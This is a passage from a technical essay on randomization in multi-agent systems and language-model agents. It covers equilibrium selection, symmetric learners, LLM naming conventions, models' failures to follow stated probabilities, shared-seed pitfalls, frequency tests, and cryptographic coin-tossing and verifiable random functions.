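Optimism also doesn't help agents choose between two equally good outcomes. In Claus and Boutilier's penalty game, the agents earn 10 if both play their first action or both play their third, but are penalized if one plays the first and the other the third. Agents that judged each action only by its best result did badly, because both actions looked equally promising. Those that also considered which action their partner was likely to play reached an outcome worth 10 every time. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) makes the general point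 that if each agent independently picks its part of some best joint action, the combined result can be arbitrarily bad.

Lenient learners do get past this, but sometimes slowly. In one of Wei and Luke's runs with extreme leniency, both agents valued both actions at nearly 10 for about 6,500 rounds before one happened to settle on an action. The other followed about 250 rounds later. Announcing random ranks would have decided which action to use in one round.

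Exploring for too long can undo a good result. In one run with random payoffs, both agents rated the best action highest at about round 2,000, but they had abandoned it by about round 2,500 because each agent's experiments kept penalizing the other. Wei and Luke reduce this risk by having agents stop exploring entirely once their average temperature falls below 2. This doesn't always work, because the agents don't all reach that point at the same time.

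### Newer ways to reach the better equilibrium

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, replace rules of thumb such as leniency with a single formula. An agent gives high payoffs extra weight by ranking its actions by the average of e^(*βr*) instead of the average of *r*. A larger *β* makes the agent more optimistic, while a *β* close to zero gives almost the ordinary ranking. In the climbing game, when each agent's partner chooses each action with equal probability, a *β* above about 0.13 makes both agents prefer their first action.

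Zhang and colleagues tested the idea in a simple grid world with a safe but inferior position and a better one that carries a penalty if the partner strays. Ordinary learners spent most of their time at the safe position, while optimistic learners spent most of theirs at the better one. Because the agents computed their values exactly, this doesn't show how well they would learn from experience.

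In a second task, two agents did learn from experience to balance a ball on a table. The best optimistic setting scored 169.2, compared with 167.9 for hysteretic Q-learning and 167.1 for plain Q-learning. With ten runs per method and standard deviations between 1.6 and 4.1, differences this small could be due to chance.

Better sampling doesn't solve the problem either. *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies* (2025) aims to make learning from random samples more reliable. In most of its games, including the climbing game, the correct average update at the start of training points away from the best outcome, so estimating that update more accurately would only lead agents away from the best outcome more reliably. For its experiments, the paper changed the payoffs so that the first updates would encourage cooperation. A designer who controls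 the training reward can do the same. In the climbing game, raising the payoff of 11 to more than 41 would make a0 and b0 the best actions even against a random partner.

Optimism becomes riskier in large teams. In *QSIM*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study methods that train a team by looking for the combination of actions with the highest estimated value. The highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high, and the researchers' upper bound on this error doubles when the number of agents quadruples. QSIM replaces the highest estimate with a weighted average over combinations in which one agent changes its action, with more weight when the new action has similar effects. Li and colleagues report better and more stable learning on several benchmarks, including matrix games, the family that the climbing game belongs to.

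Agents that can read each other's plans may not need to explore. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, language models write their strategies as readable code and revise them in response to their partner's code. In the climbing game, both commit to the action that yields 11. If the designer already knows the payoffs, writing the best pair of actions into the agents' instructions is simpler still.

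### When identical agents learn together

Exploration can also fail because the learners are too similar. In the charging-bay game, suppose robots A and B go left with probabilities *p* and *q*, and gradually adjust these to raise their expected payoff, *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). This payoff rises with *p* at a rate of 1 − 2*q* and with *q* at a rate of 1 − 2*p*. If both robots start at 0.3, they make the same adjustment every time until both reach 0.5, where they stay, colliding half the time.

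If the robots start slightly apart, the gap between *p* and *q* grows in proportion to its size. With a learning rate of 0.01, it grows by 2% per step, or about 52-fold in 200 steps. In that time, a starting gap of 0.02 grows enough for the robots to separate completely, while a gap of 0.002 reaches only about 0.1 and barely raises the payoff. The coin-tossing equilibrium is therefore unstable, but identical learners stay in it because the gap between them starts at zero and never grows.

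*The Symmetry Trap*, a 2026 ICML paper by Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues, proves a general version for games that reward choosing differently. Agents that are initialized identically and learn by following the gradient converge to the only mixed equilibrium in which they all behave alike, even though a difference between them would destabilize it. The paper also derives a threshold, *δ**, below which differences between the agents' designs are too small for them to escape the trap. In the charging-bay example, limited training time creates such a threshold.

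Karuturi and colleagues report large welfare gaps and sharp changes at the predicted thresholds in three sets of experiments: one with simple learning agents, one with language models playing repeated Hawk-Dove (also called Chicken), and one with firms choosing how much to produce. The theorem applies to the language-model experiments only by analogy, because a language model doesn't normally update its weights between rounds of a game.

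The remedy depends on whether the agents share a network. If they have separate networks that start out identical, letting each learn from its own random draws will usually make them diverge. If they all use one network, every update changes all of them equally, so they can't diverge unless each gets an ID, a role or a private draw as an extra input. Staying symmetrical also does less harm when there are more options. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves that choosing evenly at random is the only neutral strategy for two players who can't tell their options apart, and with ten options two such players choose differently 90% of the time.

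Sometimes randomness keeps agents out of an arrangement that benefits them and harms others. *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture* models two sellers that take pricing advice from the same AI, which is periodically retrained on the results. If the AI's advice varies enough around its underlying tendency, only competitive pricing is stable. Above a critical level of consistency, high prices can also sustain themselves. Making such a system more reproducible could therefore raise prices for the sellers' customers.

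### Counting the errors needed to escape

Random errors can move a group out of a bad equilibrium, but they can also move it out of a good one. In the stag hunt, a player who hunts stag gets 4 if their partner does too and 0 otherwise, while a player who hunts hare always gets 3. Everyone hunting stag and everyone hunting hare are both equilibria, but in the second everyone gets 3 instead of 4.

Suppose 20 agents each play against all the others every round and then switch to whatever would have done best. Stag is the better choice only if at least three quarters of the others hunt it. About 15 agents must therefore try stag by mistake in the same round to move the group from hare to stag, while five mistakes are enough to move it from stag to hare.

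| Chance that each agent errs | At least 5 of 20 err (enough to leave stag) | At least 15 of 20 err (needed to leave hare) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3 rounds in 4 | Once in 23,000 rounds |
| 10% | Once in 23 rounds | Once in 100 billion rounds |
| 1% | Once in 730,000 rounds | Once in about 7 × 10²⁵ rounds |

At one round per second, 100 billion rounds take more than 3,000 years. An error rate high enough to make the group stop hunting hare within a day would also make it impossible for the group to sustain stag hunting.

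The general theory began with two 1993 papers, *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* by the economists Kandori, Mailath and Rob, and *The Evolution of Conventions* by Peyton Young. They call a state stochastically stable if the group still spends a substantial share of its time there as the error rate approaches zero. In a game like this one, the stochastically stable state is the equilibrium that takes more errors to leave, even if its payoff is lower. With these payoffs, rare independent errors favor hare.

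Changing the payoffs can reverse this. If a failed stag hunt had a payoff of 2.5 instead of 0, hunting stag would be worthwhile once a third of the others did it, and the stag equilibrium would become the harder one to leave. A company could do something similar by compensating agents that try a new procedure before the others adopt it.

The amount of exploration can also determine which equilibria exist. In the stag hunt, agents that use the Boltzmann rule at a temperature of 0.25 can keep hunting stag about 97% of the time. At a temperature of 1, that equilibrium disappears, and in the only one left, they hunt stag about 6% of the time. But more exploration isn't always worse. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) studies two learners whose actions change their environment. The number of stable equilibria and whether the learners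 cooperate more than half the time depend on how much they explore and how much they value future rewards.

Exploration works far better when one agent's error is enough to leave a poor arrangement. Suppose four people in a row each choose red or green, and neighbors should have different colors. They start with red, green, green, red. The two in the middle clash, but either of them would still clash with one neighbor after switching, so nobody has a reason to move. If the second person switches to red anyway, they still have one clash, now with the first person. The first person has no other neighbor, so they can switch to green, which resolves the last clash.

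Shirado and Christakis tested this idea on people in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* (2017). They placed 4,000 people in 230 networks of 20 positions. Each player chose one of three colors, saw only the neighbors' colors, and had to help the whole network reach a state in which no neighbors shared a color. In most networks, bots held three of the positions. The researchers varied whether these positions were central, peripheral or random, and whether the bots chose a color at random 0%, 10% or 30% of the time. Otherwise, the bots picked the color that matched the fewest neighbors.

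Bots with 10% noise in central positions helped most, cutting the median time to a solution by 55.6%, from about 232 seconds to 103. They helped especially with harder puzzles and also improved how people who weren't next to a bot dealt with one another. Three slightly random agents were enough, so a designer facing a similar problem doesn't have to make the whole team noisy. The best noise level may differ in other tasks, and the stag hunt should not be expected to show a comparable effect, because three stray agents there would only lose their payoff.

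### Conventions among language models

Language models normally sample their answers, so their choices are partly random. This randomness can lead a group to settle on a convention that nobody chose. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had groups of 24 copies of a model play a naming game. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters, gaining points if they matched and losing points if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last five interactions and didn't know that it belonged to a larger group.

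At first the agents rarely matched. By about the 15th round, the whole group used the same letter when the agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet or either of two versions of Llama 3. Agents running on Llama 2 took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

Some of the ten letters won much more often than others, even though all worked equally well and chance alone should have made each win about equally often. Agents' initial preferences explain part of this, but the imbalance also appeared in models that showed no significant preference on their first choice. The bias arose from how the agents responded to matches and mismatches they remembered, so testing one agent alone would have missed it.

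In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied how this depends on the number of agents. They measured how likely four models were to choose each of two words after every possible recent history, then simulated groups using those probabilities. Interaction could strengthen or reverse a model's initial preference, or create one where there had been none. When choosing between "her" and "his", groups of Qwen or Phi agents settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o or Llama agents settled on "his", although individual agents of all four models started with nearly the same tendencies.

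In small groups, a few early random choices could decide the result, so repeated runs ended differently. In larger groups, the random choices averaged out. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended on "African" rose from 63% in the smallest groups shown to 100% in the largest. The group size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. Flint and colleagues therefore recommend considering group effects before deploying such systems at scale. Results may vary at random and seem harmless in a test with five agents, even if a deployment of five thousand would produce the same biased result every time.

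Raising the temperature is an unreliable way to move a large group off a bad convention, because independent errors mostly cancel out. A few agents that consistently use the new convention can be more effective. Ashery and colleagues found that committed minorities could overturn a convention in groups of language models, and they cite experiments with people in which about 25% of the group was enough.

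The stag hunt shows why commitment helps. If the designer instructs 12 of the 20 agents to hunt stag every round, only three of the other eight have to hunt stag by mistake in the same round for the rest to join them. At a 10% error rate, that happens about once in 26 rounds, instead of once in 100 billion without the committed agents. Until then, each committed agent earns about 2.5 per round on average instead of 3. If the designer can commit 15 agents, the other five have a reason to switch immediately, without exploration.

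## Making sure the agent's choices are really random

A rule such as "forgive 30% of defections" works only if the agent forgives that often and its opponent can't predict when. Language models rarely manage this by themselves. To randomize well, an agent has to recognize that the situation calls for chance, choose suitable probabilities, and act with those probabilities. Models can fail at any of these steps, and each failure needs a different fix.

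### Acting with a stated probability

In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) told six models to choose one letter with a stated probability and another letter otherwise, using nine probabilities from 1% to 99%. The models had no opponent and nothing to win, so the experiment tested only whether they could follow the probabilities. They made each decision in a new conversation. Three of the models, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, have public weights. The others were Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

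When the probabilities were unequal, the models nearly always picked the more likely letter if they reasoned before answering. Haiku and Gemini did so in all 960 of their replies, and Luna in all but six. A model that followed the instructions would have picked the less likely letter about 166 times. Reasoning raised Qwen's average error from 9.1 percentage points to 18.4.

*Failure to Mix* (Yang and Zhang, 2025) had found the same pattern in eight earlier models. When the prompt asked for "1" 49% of the time, the models answered "0" nearly every time. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "sun" far more often than "moon" when both were supposed to be equally likely, but it never chose "sun" when the requested share was 49%. So the models' answers do depend on the stated probabilities, but the models treat the more likely option as the right answer.

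Language models can describe a distribution that they can't follow. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to answer "A" 70% of the time and "B" 30% of the time, and it answered "A" in all 200 calls. When they asked it to write out the distribution in a single reply, it gave 70 and 30. Asked for a random number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls, and when told not to pick 42, it gave 37 in 52%.

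The training that turns a raw language model into an assistant seems to make this worse. Jang and colleagues measured the gap between requested and actual frequencies in the OLMo-2 models, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The gap grew from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 after successive stages of this training. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compared 15 base models with their instruction-tuned versions, and all 15 picked numbers less evenly after tuning. But base models also miss many targets and are harder to direct, so using them wouldn't solve the problem.

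An attacker can exploit these biases. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026), Gemini models acted as a security patrol that inspects one of four servers, with instructions to choose each equally often. An attacker that always hits the least inspected server would succeed 75% of the time against a patrol that did so, but would have succeeded 96.6% to 99.9% of the time against the models. Gemini 3.1 Pro was easier to exploit than the smaller Gemini 3 Flash.

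### What happens when models see their past choices

A model that can see its earlier choices could use them to correct its frequencies. In another of Foster's experiments, the models made ten decisions in a row with a list of their previous choices in the prompt. When the two letters were supposed to be equally likely, five of the six models moved to between 49% and 55%. However, they did so by switching letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions, while independent random choices would switch about half the time.

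All 48 of Gemma's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, while random choice would produce that split in about 12 of them. An opponent that notices Gemma alternating between the letters can predict most of its moves, even though the overall frequencies are right. When the stated probability was one third, Gemma filled a quota instead, picking the letter exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences. Random choice would again do this in about 12.

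Asking for several answers in one reply has a similar effect. When Yang and Zhang asked for two answers with a 49% chance of "1", the first was almost always "0" and the second almost always "1". In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked Llama 3.1 models for ten random numbers from 0 to 10. The instruction-tuned versions most often produced sequences with no repeats, which would happen by chance about once in 650 tries.

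### Recognizing that a game calls for chance

In a game, the agent has to decide for itself whether to randomize and with what probabilities. Foster tested this with a version of matching pennies in which Row wants to match and one of Row's prizes is multiplied by *k* (2, 4 or 8). These are the dollar prizes for a base of $100, with Row's first.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
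| **Row plays Top** | 100*k*, 100 | 100, 200 |
| **Row plays Bottom** | 100, 200 | 200, 100 |

If Column plays Left with probability *q*, Row expects 100*kq* + 100(1 − *q*) from Top and 100*q* + 200(1 − *q*) from Bottom. These are equal when *q* = 1/*k*. The same calculation for Column shows that Row should play Top half the time, whatever *k* is. A bigger prize for Top should therefore change only Column's behavior.

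The models responded to their own prize instead. At *k* = 8, they played Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies when they reasoned first. People in an earlier experiment played it 96% of the time. Foster read a sample of the models' replies and found that Gemma, Qwen and Haiku typically calculated the equilibrium mix and then argued for a single action. In one reply, Gemma wrote that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then continued, "But since I have to pick one", and chose Top.

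When playing as Row at *k* = 2, all six models chose Top about half the time, but this was due to the order in which the prompt listed the actions. Gemma chose the first action listed in all 1,440 replies. Foster had listed each action first in half the prompts, so Gemma chose both equally often.

Picking one action isn't necessarily a mistake in a game that the agent will play only once, because both actions have the same payoff in equilibrium. Foster's prompt described a one-time decision and didn't tell the models to randomize. It becomes a problem when a company runs many copies of the model. If they all reason their way to the same action, an opponent that has met a few of them can predict what the rest will do, and copies that need to act differently from each other will fail to. Two copies of Haiku playing Row at *k* = 2 chose the same action 97% of the time.

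Foster then gave the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1, and let them decide whether and how to use it. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result without the tool, then with it. Errors are in percentage points. The last column shows how much an opponent could earn above its equilibrium payoff after studying the model's replies.

| Model | Error with stated probabilities | Share of game decisions using the tool (*k* = 4 and 8) | Error in the game | Opponent's extra gain |
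|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 → 2.1 | 99% | 17.3 → 2.2 | 26% → −1.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 → 2.7 | 85% | 19.5 → 4.8 | 24% → 3.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 → 1.0 | 94% | 25.2 → 5.4 | 56% → 13.7% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 → 1.4 | 62% | 22.2 → 8.5 | 22% → 3.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 → 3.0 | 62% | 17.1 → 12.0 | 16% → 6.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 → 0.9 | 7% | 18.5 → 19.1 | 24% → 11.1% |

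When the prompt stated the probabilities, the tool solved the problem almost completely, and the remaining errors are about what chance alone would produce in samples of this size. In the game, Gemma seldom used the tool when the prize for Top was large, so it did not treat the game as one that called for a random choice. Nemotron nearly always used the tool but chose the wrong probabilities. As Column at *k* = 8, it played Left 31% of the time instead of 12.5%.

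Foster concludes that all the models except Haiku and Luna remained exploitable, four of the six. The evidence for excepting Luna is weak. Its estimated loss was almost the same as Qwen's, but Foster collected only a quarter as many replies from it, so the margin of error was wide enough to include zero.

*Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (Yang, 2025), an older experiment, also separated the decision to randomize from the ability to do it. Five models played a game in which both players race one of their seven horses in each round and can use each horse only once. Choosing at random among the remaining horses is an equilibrium. In every round, the software offered each model a random pick that it could accept or ignore. The stronger models tended to accept once the prompt explained that random play was an equilibrium, but the weaker ones kept to their own plans. The stronger models also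 sensibly stopped randomizing against predictable opponents, since they could win by exploiting them.

The newer models seem no better than the 2025 models at producing randomness themselves, but they use random numbers well when they have them. When the probabilities were stated, even the smallest of Foster's models requested a random number in more than 99% of decisions. Models are still unreliable at deciding when to request one.

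### Why temperature is a poor substitute

Raising the temperature may do little to randomize an agent's choice of action. Temperature affects how the next token is sampled, but a model that reasons has often chosen an action before it writes its answer, so the extra variation then mostly changes the wording.

Even when each action is a single token, the same temperature gives different probabilities under different prompts, because the prompt changes the gap between the model's internal scores for the two actions. By the Boltzmann formula, the model picks the lower-scoring action with probability 1/(1 + e^(gap/*T*)), where *T* is the temperature.

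| | Score gap of 2 | Score gap of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-scoring action at *T* = 1 | 12% | Less than one in a million |
| Lower-scoring action at *T* = 2 | 27% | 0.09% |
| Temperature needed for 30% | 2.4 | 16.5 |

Jang and colleagues measured gaps of more than 14 in GPT-4o, whose maximum temperature is 2. A small change in the prompt can alter the gap, so a temperature that worked in testing could stop working when the designer rewords an instruction.

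A higher temperature also pushes choices toward an even split, whatever the target is. As Column at *k* = 8, Gemma should have played Left 12.5% of the time, but it did so 28% of the time at a temperature of 0.25 and 32% at 1.5. Qwen got closer to the stated probabilities as its temperature rose to 1, but then stopped improving, and at 1.5 about 15% of its replies were unusable. Gu and colleagues tried temperatures as high as 10, but the models they tested still failed the statistical tests and often didn't give a readable answer.

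Some models no longer offer the setting. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, that model ignores any temperature it receives.

### When separate copies draw the same numbers

Copies of an agent can each look random and still make the same choices. At temperature 0, identical prompts should give identical actions. A cache has the same effect if it returns one agent's stored answer to the next agent that sends the same prompt.

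Shared seeds, which make separate random number generators produce the same numbers, are harder to spot. Many companies run language models with a program called vLLM. Its documentation page *Reproducibility* says that the seed is 0 unless the user changes it, which keeps results consistent between runs even when the temperature is above zero. If ten robots each run their own copy of vLLM and send it the same prompts, they may all choose the same charging bay. The page also says that vLLM doesn't guarantee identical results by default, so a designer can't count on the copies to match or to differ.

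Cloud services can copy a random number generator along with the program that uses it. To start programs quickly, Amazon's AWS can save a snapshot of a running program's memory and launch many copies from it. AWS's *Working with snapshots* warns that if the program prepared its random numbers before the snapshot, every copy will share them. AWS's *Handling uniqueness with Lambda SnapStart* adds that the snapshot preserves the internal state of every generator in the program.

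Letting the model write its own sampling code doesn't avoid the problem. When Gu and colleagues let Gemini models run Python, each new session returned the same number, probably because the environment fixed the seed. Prompting the models to use the current time as the seed improved results, but agents that start together can still get the same seed. One example in the SnapStart guide sets the seed from a millisecond clock. If a thousand agents start at random moments within the same second, each has a 63% chance of sharing its seed with at least one other.

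It is safer to use a cryptographic generator that takes its randomness from the operating system after the agent has started, such as Python's SystemRandom. AWS also recommends this. For a shared draw, where the agents are supposed to see the same number, one agent or server should make the draw and send it to the rest.

### Making the draw outside the model

The most reliable arrangement builds on Mori and Johnson's suggestion that ordinary code make the draw. It has four steps.

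1. The designer decides which events call for a draw, such as a collision or an opponent's defection, and writes this into the code.
2. The designer lists the actions and their probabilities, for example left 50%, right 30% and wait 20%.
3. When the event occurs, the code gets a number between 0 and 1 from the operating system and finds the action whose range contains it. Here left covers 0 to 0.5, right covers 0.5 to 0.8, and wait covers the rest, so 0.64 means right.
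4. The code carries out the action itself, or tells the model to do so and blocks the alternatives.

The first step prevents Gemma's failure and the second prevents Nemotron's. If the right probabilities depend on details that only the model can judge, the model can propose them and the code can check that they add up to 1 and stay within set limits. Jang and colleagues showed that models are reasonably good at stating a distribution, but Nemotron's results are a reason to test models' proposals in games.

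The code should make only one draw per decision. Suppose an action has a 10% probability, but the agent may draw up to four times and stop when it gets the result it wants. An agent that wants that action will take it 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴). Foster allowed up to four draws, but the models almost never asked for more than one.

If no outside generator is available, a prompt can help. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) have the model write a random string of characters and then calculate its choice from it, for example by adding up the character codes and taking the remainder after division. In tests on five models, this usually reduced the deviation from the target by 70% to 99%. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models favor certain characters in such strings and concludes that a single string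 is an unreliable source of randomness. The method also can't make copies choose differently if they share a sampling seed, because they would write the same string.

The same paper objects that a model needing an outside generator has "merely memorized the vocabulary of probability". This matters to researchers studying what models can do, but a designer only needs the agent to act correctly. Yang and Zhang raise a more practical difficulty. In open-ended work, it may be unclear where chance is needed, and it may be impossible to list the options. The procedure suits choices that a designer can specify, such as who goes first, how long to wait and whether to forgive.

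### Checking frequencies

A designer can check an agent's frequencies with a chi-square test. For each action, the designer squares the difference between the observed and expected counts and divides by the expected count, then adds up the results. With two actions, a total above 3.84 would occur about 5% of the time if the agent were following the stated probabilities.

Foster's results for Gemini without the tool show why the test should be run separately for each version of the prompt. Gemini was supposed to choose the named letter half the time.

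| Position of the named letter | Times chosen | Expected | Chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed first | 21 of 60 | 30 | 5.4 |
| Listed second | 40 of 60 | 30 | 6.7 |
| Both together | 61 of 120 | 60 | 0.03 |

Taken together, the replies look almost perfectly random, but the agent fails the test in each position. A designer should therefore change the order and names of the options and test each version. About 400 decisions per version are enough to estimate a frequency to within about 5 percentage points. Each decision needs its own call because, as *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) points out, a list of choices in one reply doesn't show whether the model can choose independently.

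The order of the decisions matters as well. An agent that strictly alternates between two actions gets a perfect chi-square of zero. Counting how often consecutive choices differ will catch this. If an agent takes an action with probability *p* and its choices are independent, consecutive choices should differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 50% for a fair coin and 42% when *p* is 0.3. Dividing the decisions into blocks of ten will also reveal an agent that is filling a quota, because its counts will barely vary from block to block.

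### Checking independence between copies

Suppose copies A and B of an agent should each forgive 30% of defections, and a designer puts both through the same 200 situations at the same time. How often each copy forgives can't show whether the two forgive in the same situations.

| | B forgives | B retaliates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A forgives** | 48 | 18 | 66 |
| **A retaliates** | 10 | 124 | 134 |
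| **Total** | 58 | 142 | 200 |

Both copies pass the frequency test, with chi-square values of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. But they make the same choice in 172 of 200 cases, or 86%, while independent copies should agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², or 58% of the time. Both forgave in 48 cases, compared with about 19 (66 × 58/200) expected from independent copies. A chi-square test on the four combinations of their choices gives about 91, far above the threshold of 3.84, and the correlation between the copies is 0.68. The designer should look for a shared seed, a cache or a common snapshot.

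Two hundred pairs are enough to find a correlation this strong, but reliably detecting one of 0.05 takes about 3,000. Correlations that small still matter when 100 agents share a server. With that many agents, it is easier to count how many choose the action in each round and compare the variance of those counts with *Np*(1 − *p*), the value for independent agents. A much larger variance means the agents' choices are positively correlated.

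A test of several copies of an agent has to run them as they will run in real use, starting at the same moment from the same image with any caches switched on. Running them one after another on a developer's computer could hide that copies seeded from the clock can get the same seed when they start together. Testing the output also can't show whether an opponent knows the seed, because the numbers look random to everyone else. An agent that faces opponents therefore needs a cryptographic generator whose internal state stays secret.

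## Keeping randomized agents accountable

Suppose two delivery robots from different companies meet in a corridor too narrow for both, and a fair draw decides which one backs up. The robot that backs up delivers a customer's dinner late and cold. That robot's company couldn't have predicted the delay, because it knew only the odds. It may not be able to replay the incident either, since running the program again could make the other robot back up. Nothing about the customer explains why their dinner was the one delayed. And a single cold dinner isn't enough to tell whether the company chose the odds badly or the customer was just unlucky.

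*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey et al., 2017) illustrates the last difficulty with a coin that lands heads 99 times out of 100. If an official reports tails, nobody can show that the result is wrong, because tails comes up occasionally. A corrupt official could invent the result or rerun the program until it gives the preferred answer. Rerunning is easier with a computer, which can make millions of draws in minutes, than with a lottery ball machine, which allows only a few an hour.

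A company can announce the odds its robot uses, such as backing up in half of all standoffs. The other company or a regulator can approve those odds in advance, and a tester can check that the robot follows them. In this respect, such a robot can be easier to oversee than a language model that settles each standoff by its own judgment, since nobody can state beforehand how often the model will give way.

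### Four safeguards

The most important safeguard is for an agent to choose at random only among actions that would each be acceptable if it picked them deliberately, because the draw will probably select every one of them eventually. A robot may choose at random between waiting, backing up and taking another corridor. If ramming the other robot is unacceptable, it should not be included even at a 1% probability. Threats that risk disaster fail this test, because they work only if the disaster could actually happen.

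The designer should cap the probability of actions that are acceptable but do some harm, such as delaying an order. The cap should depend on how many orders the agent handles. An agent that handles 10,000 orders a day and delays 2% of them will delay about 200 a day, and a customer who orders 50 times has a 64% chance of at least one delay. The designer should also limit losing streaks. If 10,000 customers each go through ten 50-50 draws, about ten of them will lose every time. The designer can prevent this by letting anyone who has lost three draws in a row win the next. That makes some results predictable, which does little harm when agents are only settling who goes first but could help an opponent in a conflict.

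As each decision happens, the code should record the situation, the available actions, their probabilities, the policy version, the number drawn and the action taken. Suppose the policy is to delay an order when the number drawn is below 0.2. If the log for a delayed order shows 0.13, the agent followed the policy, so any complaint has to be about the policy's 20% chance of delay. If the log shows 0.64, the agent violated the policy.

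Kroll and colleagues recommend that a program making many random draws compute them all from one recorded seed, so that an investigator can repeat the whole process. The operator must keep the seed secret as long as an opponent could exploit it. Rerunning the language model is a less reliable substitute for a log. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) cites an experiment in which fixed sampling settings reproduced more than 98% of a model's tokens, but the few that differ could include the one that names the action. *EigenAI* (2026) aims for exact reproduction, so that parties who distrust each other can regenerate a disputed output. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* reports that EigenAI has achieved this on fixed types of graphics chip.

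Finally, the company should name a person who approves the probabilities and answers for the results, including the unlucky ones. An agent can do the checking, as the safety leads in Srinivasan's experiment did, but it can't answer to a customer or a court. *Verifiable Randomness for Blockchain-Based Lottery Systems* (2026) notes that people use chance partly to make decisions that nobody can blame on faulty reasoning. But a manager who sets a 2% delay rate for 10,000 orders a day has still chosen to delay about 200 of them, even though the draw picks the customers.

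### Tossing a coin between rivals

People will believe a log only if they trust whoever keeps it. When two robots belong to different companies, neither can toss a coin and announce the result, because the other can't check the toss. Having each robot announce a number and then combining the two doesn't work either, because the robot that goes second can choose its number to get the result it wants.

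Commit-and-reveal solves this with a cryptographic commitment, which Kroll and colleagues compare to a document in a sealed envelope. An agent can make one with a hash function, which turns any data into a short string. Anyone can compute the string from the data, but nobody can feasibly work backward to the data or find different data that gives the same string. Robots A and B proceed as follows.

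1. They agree that each will pick 0 or 1. If the numbers match, A goes first, and if they differ, B does.
2. Each picks its number at random, along with a long random key. It hashes its own name, the number and the key together, and sends the other robot only the hash.
3. Once both hashes have arrived, each robot reveals its number and key.
4. Each recomputes the other's hash. If it matches the one sent earlier, the number is genuine and the agreed rule decides who goes first.

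If A reveals 1 and B reveals 0, the numbers differ and B goes first. A can't improve its chances through its choice of number. Even if it always picks 1, B's number is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so A still wins half the time. To do better, A would have to know B's number before committing or change its own afterward, and the hashes prevent both. The same is true of B, so each robot can guarantee a fair result by picking 0 or 1 with equal probability. Kroll and colleagues note that this extends to larger groups, as long as at least one participant chooses at random.

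Without the key, B could hash both 0 and 1 and see which result matched the string A had sent. Without the name, A could send B's own hash back, wait for B to reveal, and then reveal the same number and key, so the numbers would always match and A would always win.

A robot can also cheat by refusing to reveal. If A reveals first, B knows the result and can stay silent when it has lost. If the robots then toss again, a single refusal raises B's chance of winning from 1/2 to 3/4, and B could keep refusing until it won. A refusal therefore has to count as a loss. This means an honest robot also loses if its connection drops before it can reveal.

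*VeriLLM* (2025), a system for checking the work of computers that jointly run a language model, skips the second round. Each computer commits to its results, and a hash of all the commitments becomes the public seed that decides which results to check. This is quicker, but if the last computer to commit can see the other commitments, it can try variations of its own until one produces a favorable seed. *VeriLLM* states that nobody can predict the seed when committing, but that is true only if the system prevents this.

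### Draws that others can check afterward

When an agent forgives defections at random, its opponent must not be able to predict the draw, but should be able to verify later that the agent kept to its stated odds. The agent can meet both requirements by using a verifiable random function to make the draw.

1. The agent generates a secret key and a matching public key, and publishes the public key before the first encounter.
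2. For each decision, it combines the secret key with a label that both sides know, such as "round 17". The function returns a number that looks random, along with a proof.
3. The agent's code scales the number to lie between 0 and 1, and forgives if it is below, say, 0.3.
4. The agent reveals the number and the proof. Using the public key, the opponent checks that this is the correct number for round 17.

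*Verifiable Random Functions (VRFs)*, the specification by Goldberg, Reyzin and colleagues, describes VRFs built on two common kinds of cryptography. An ordinary digital signature may not be a safe replacement for a VRF because, as NCC Group's *Reviewing Verifiable Random Functions* points out, signing methods can be partly non-deterministic. An agent might therefore be able to produce several valid signatures for the same round and use whichever gave the result it wanted.

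Although the opponent can't predict the draws, the agent can compute all of them in advance, so it could generate thousands of keys and publish the one with the most convenient sequence. To prevent this, the opponent can supply a random number after seeing the public key, and that number becomes part of every label. Both sides also have to fix the labels in advance because, as Kroll and colleagues warn, a decision-maker who knows the coming random values can get the results it wants by reordering the cases.

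A public randomness beacon suits draws that many people need to trust and that don't have to be secret. NIST, the US standards agency, runs a prototype that publishes a new string of 512 random bits every minute. To use it for a lottery, the organizer first publishes the list of entrants, the rule and which future string the lottery will use, such as the one due at noon tomorrow. Once that string is out, anyone can hash it with each entrant's ID, and the entrant with the lowest result wins.

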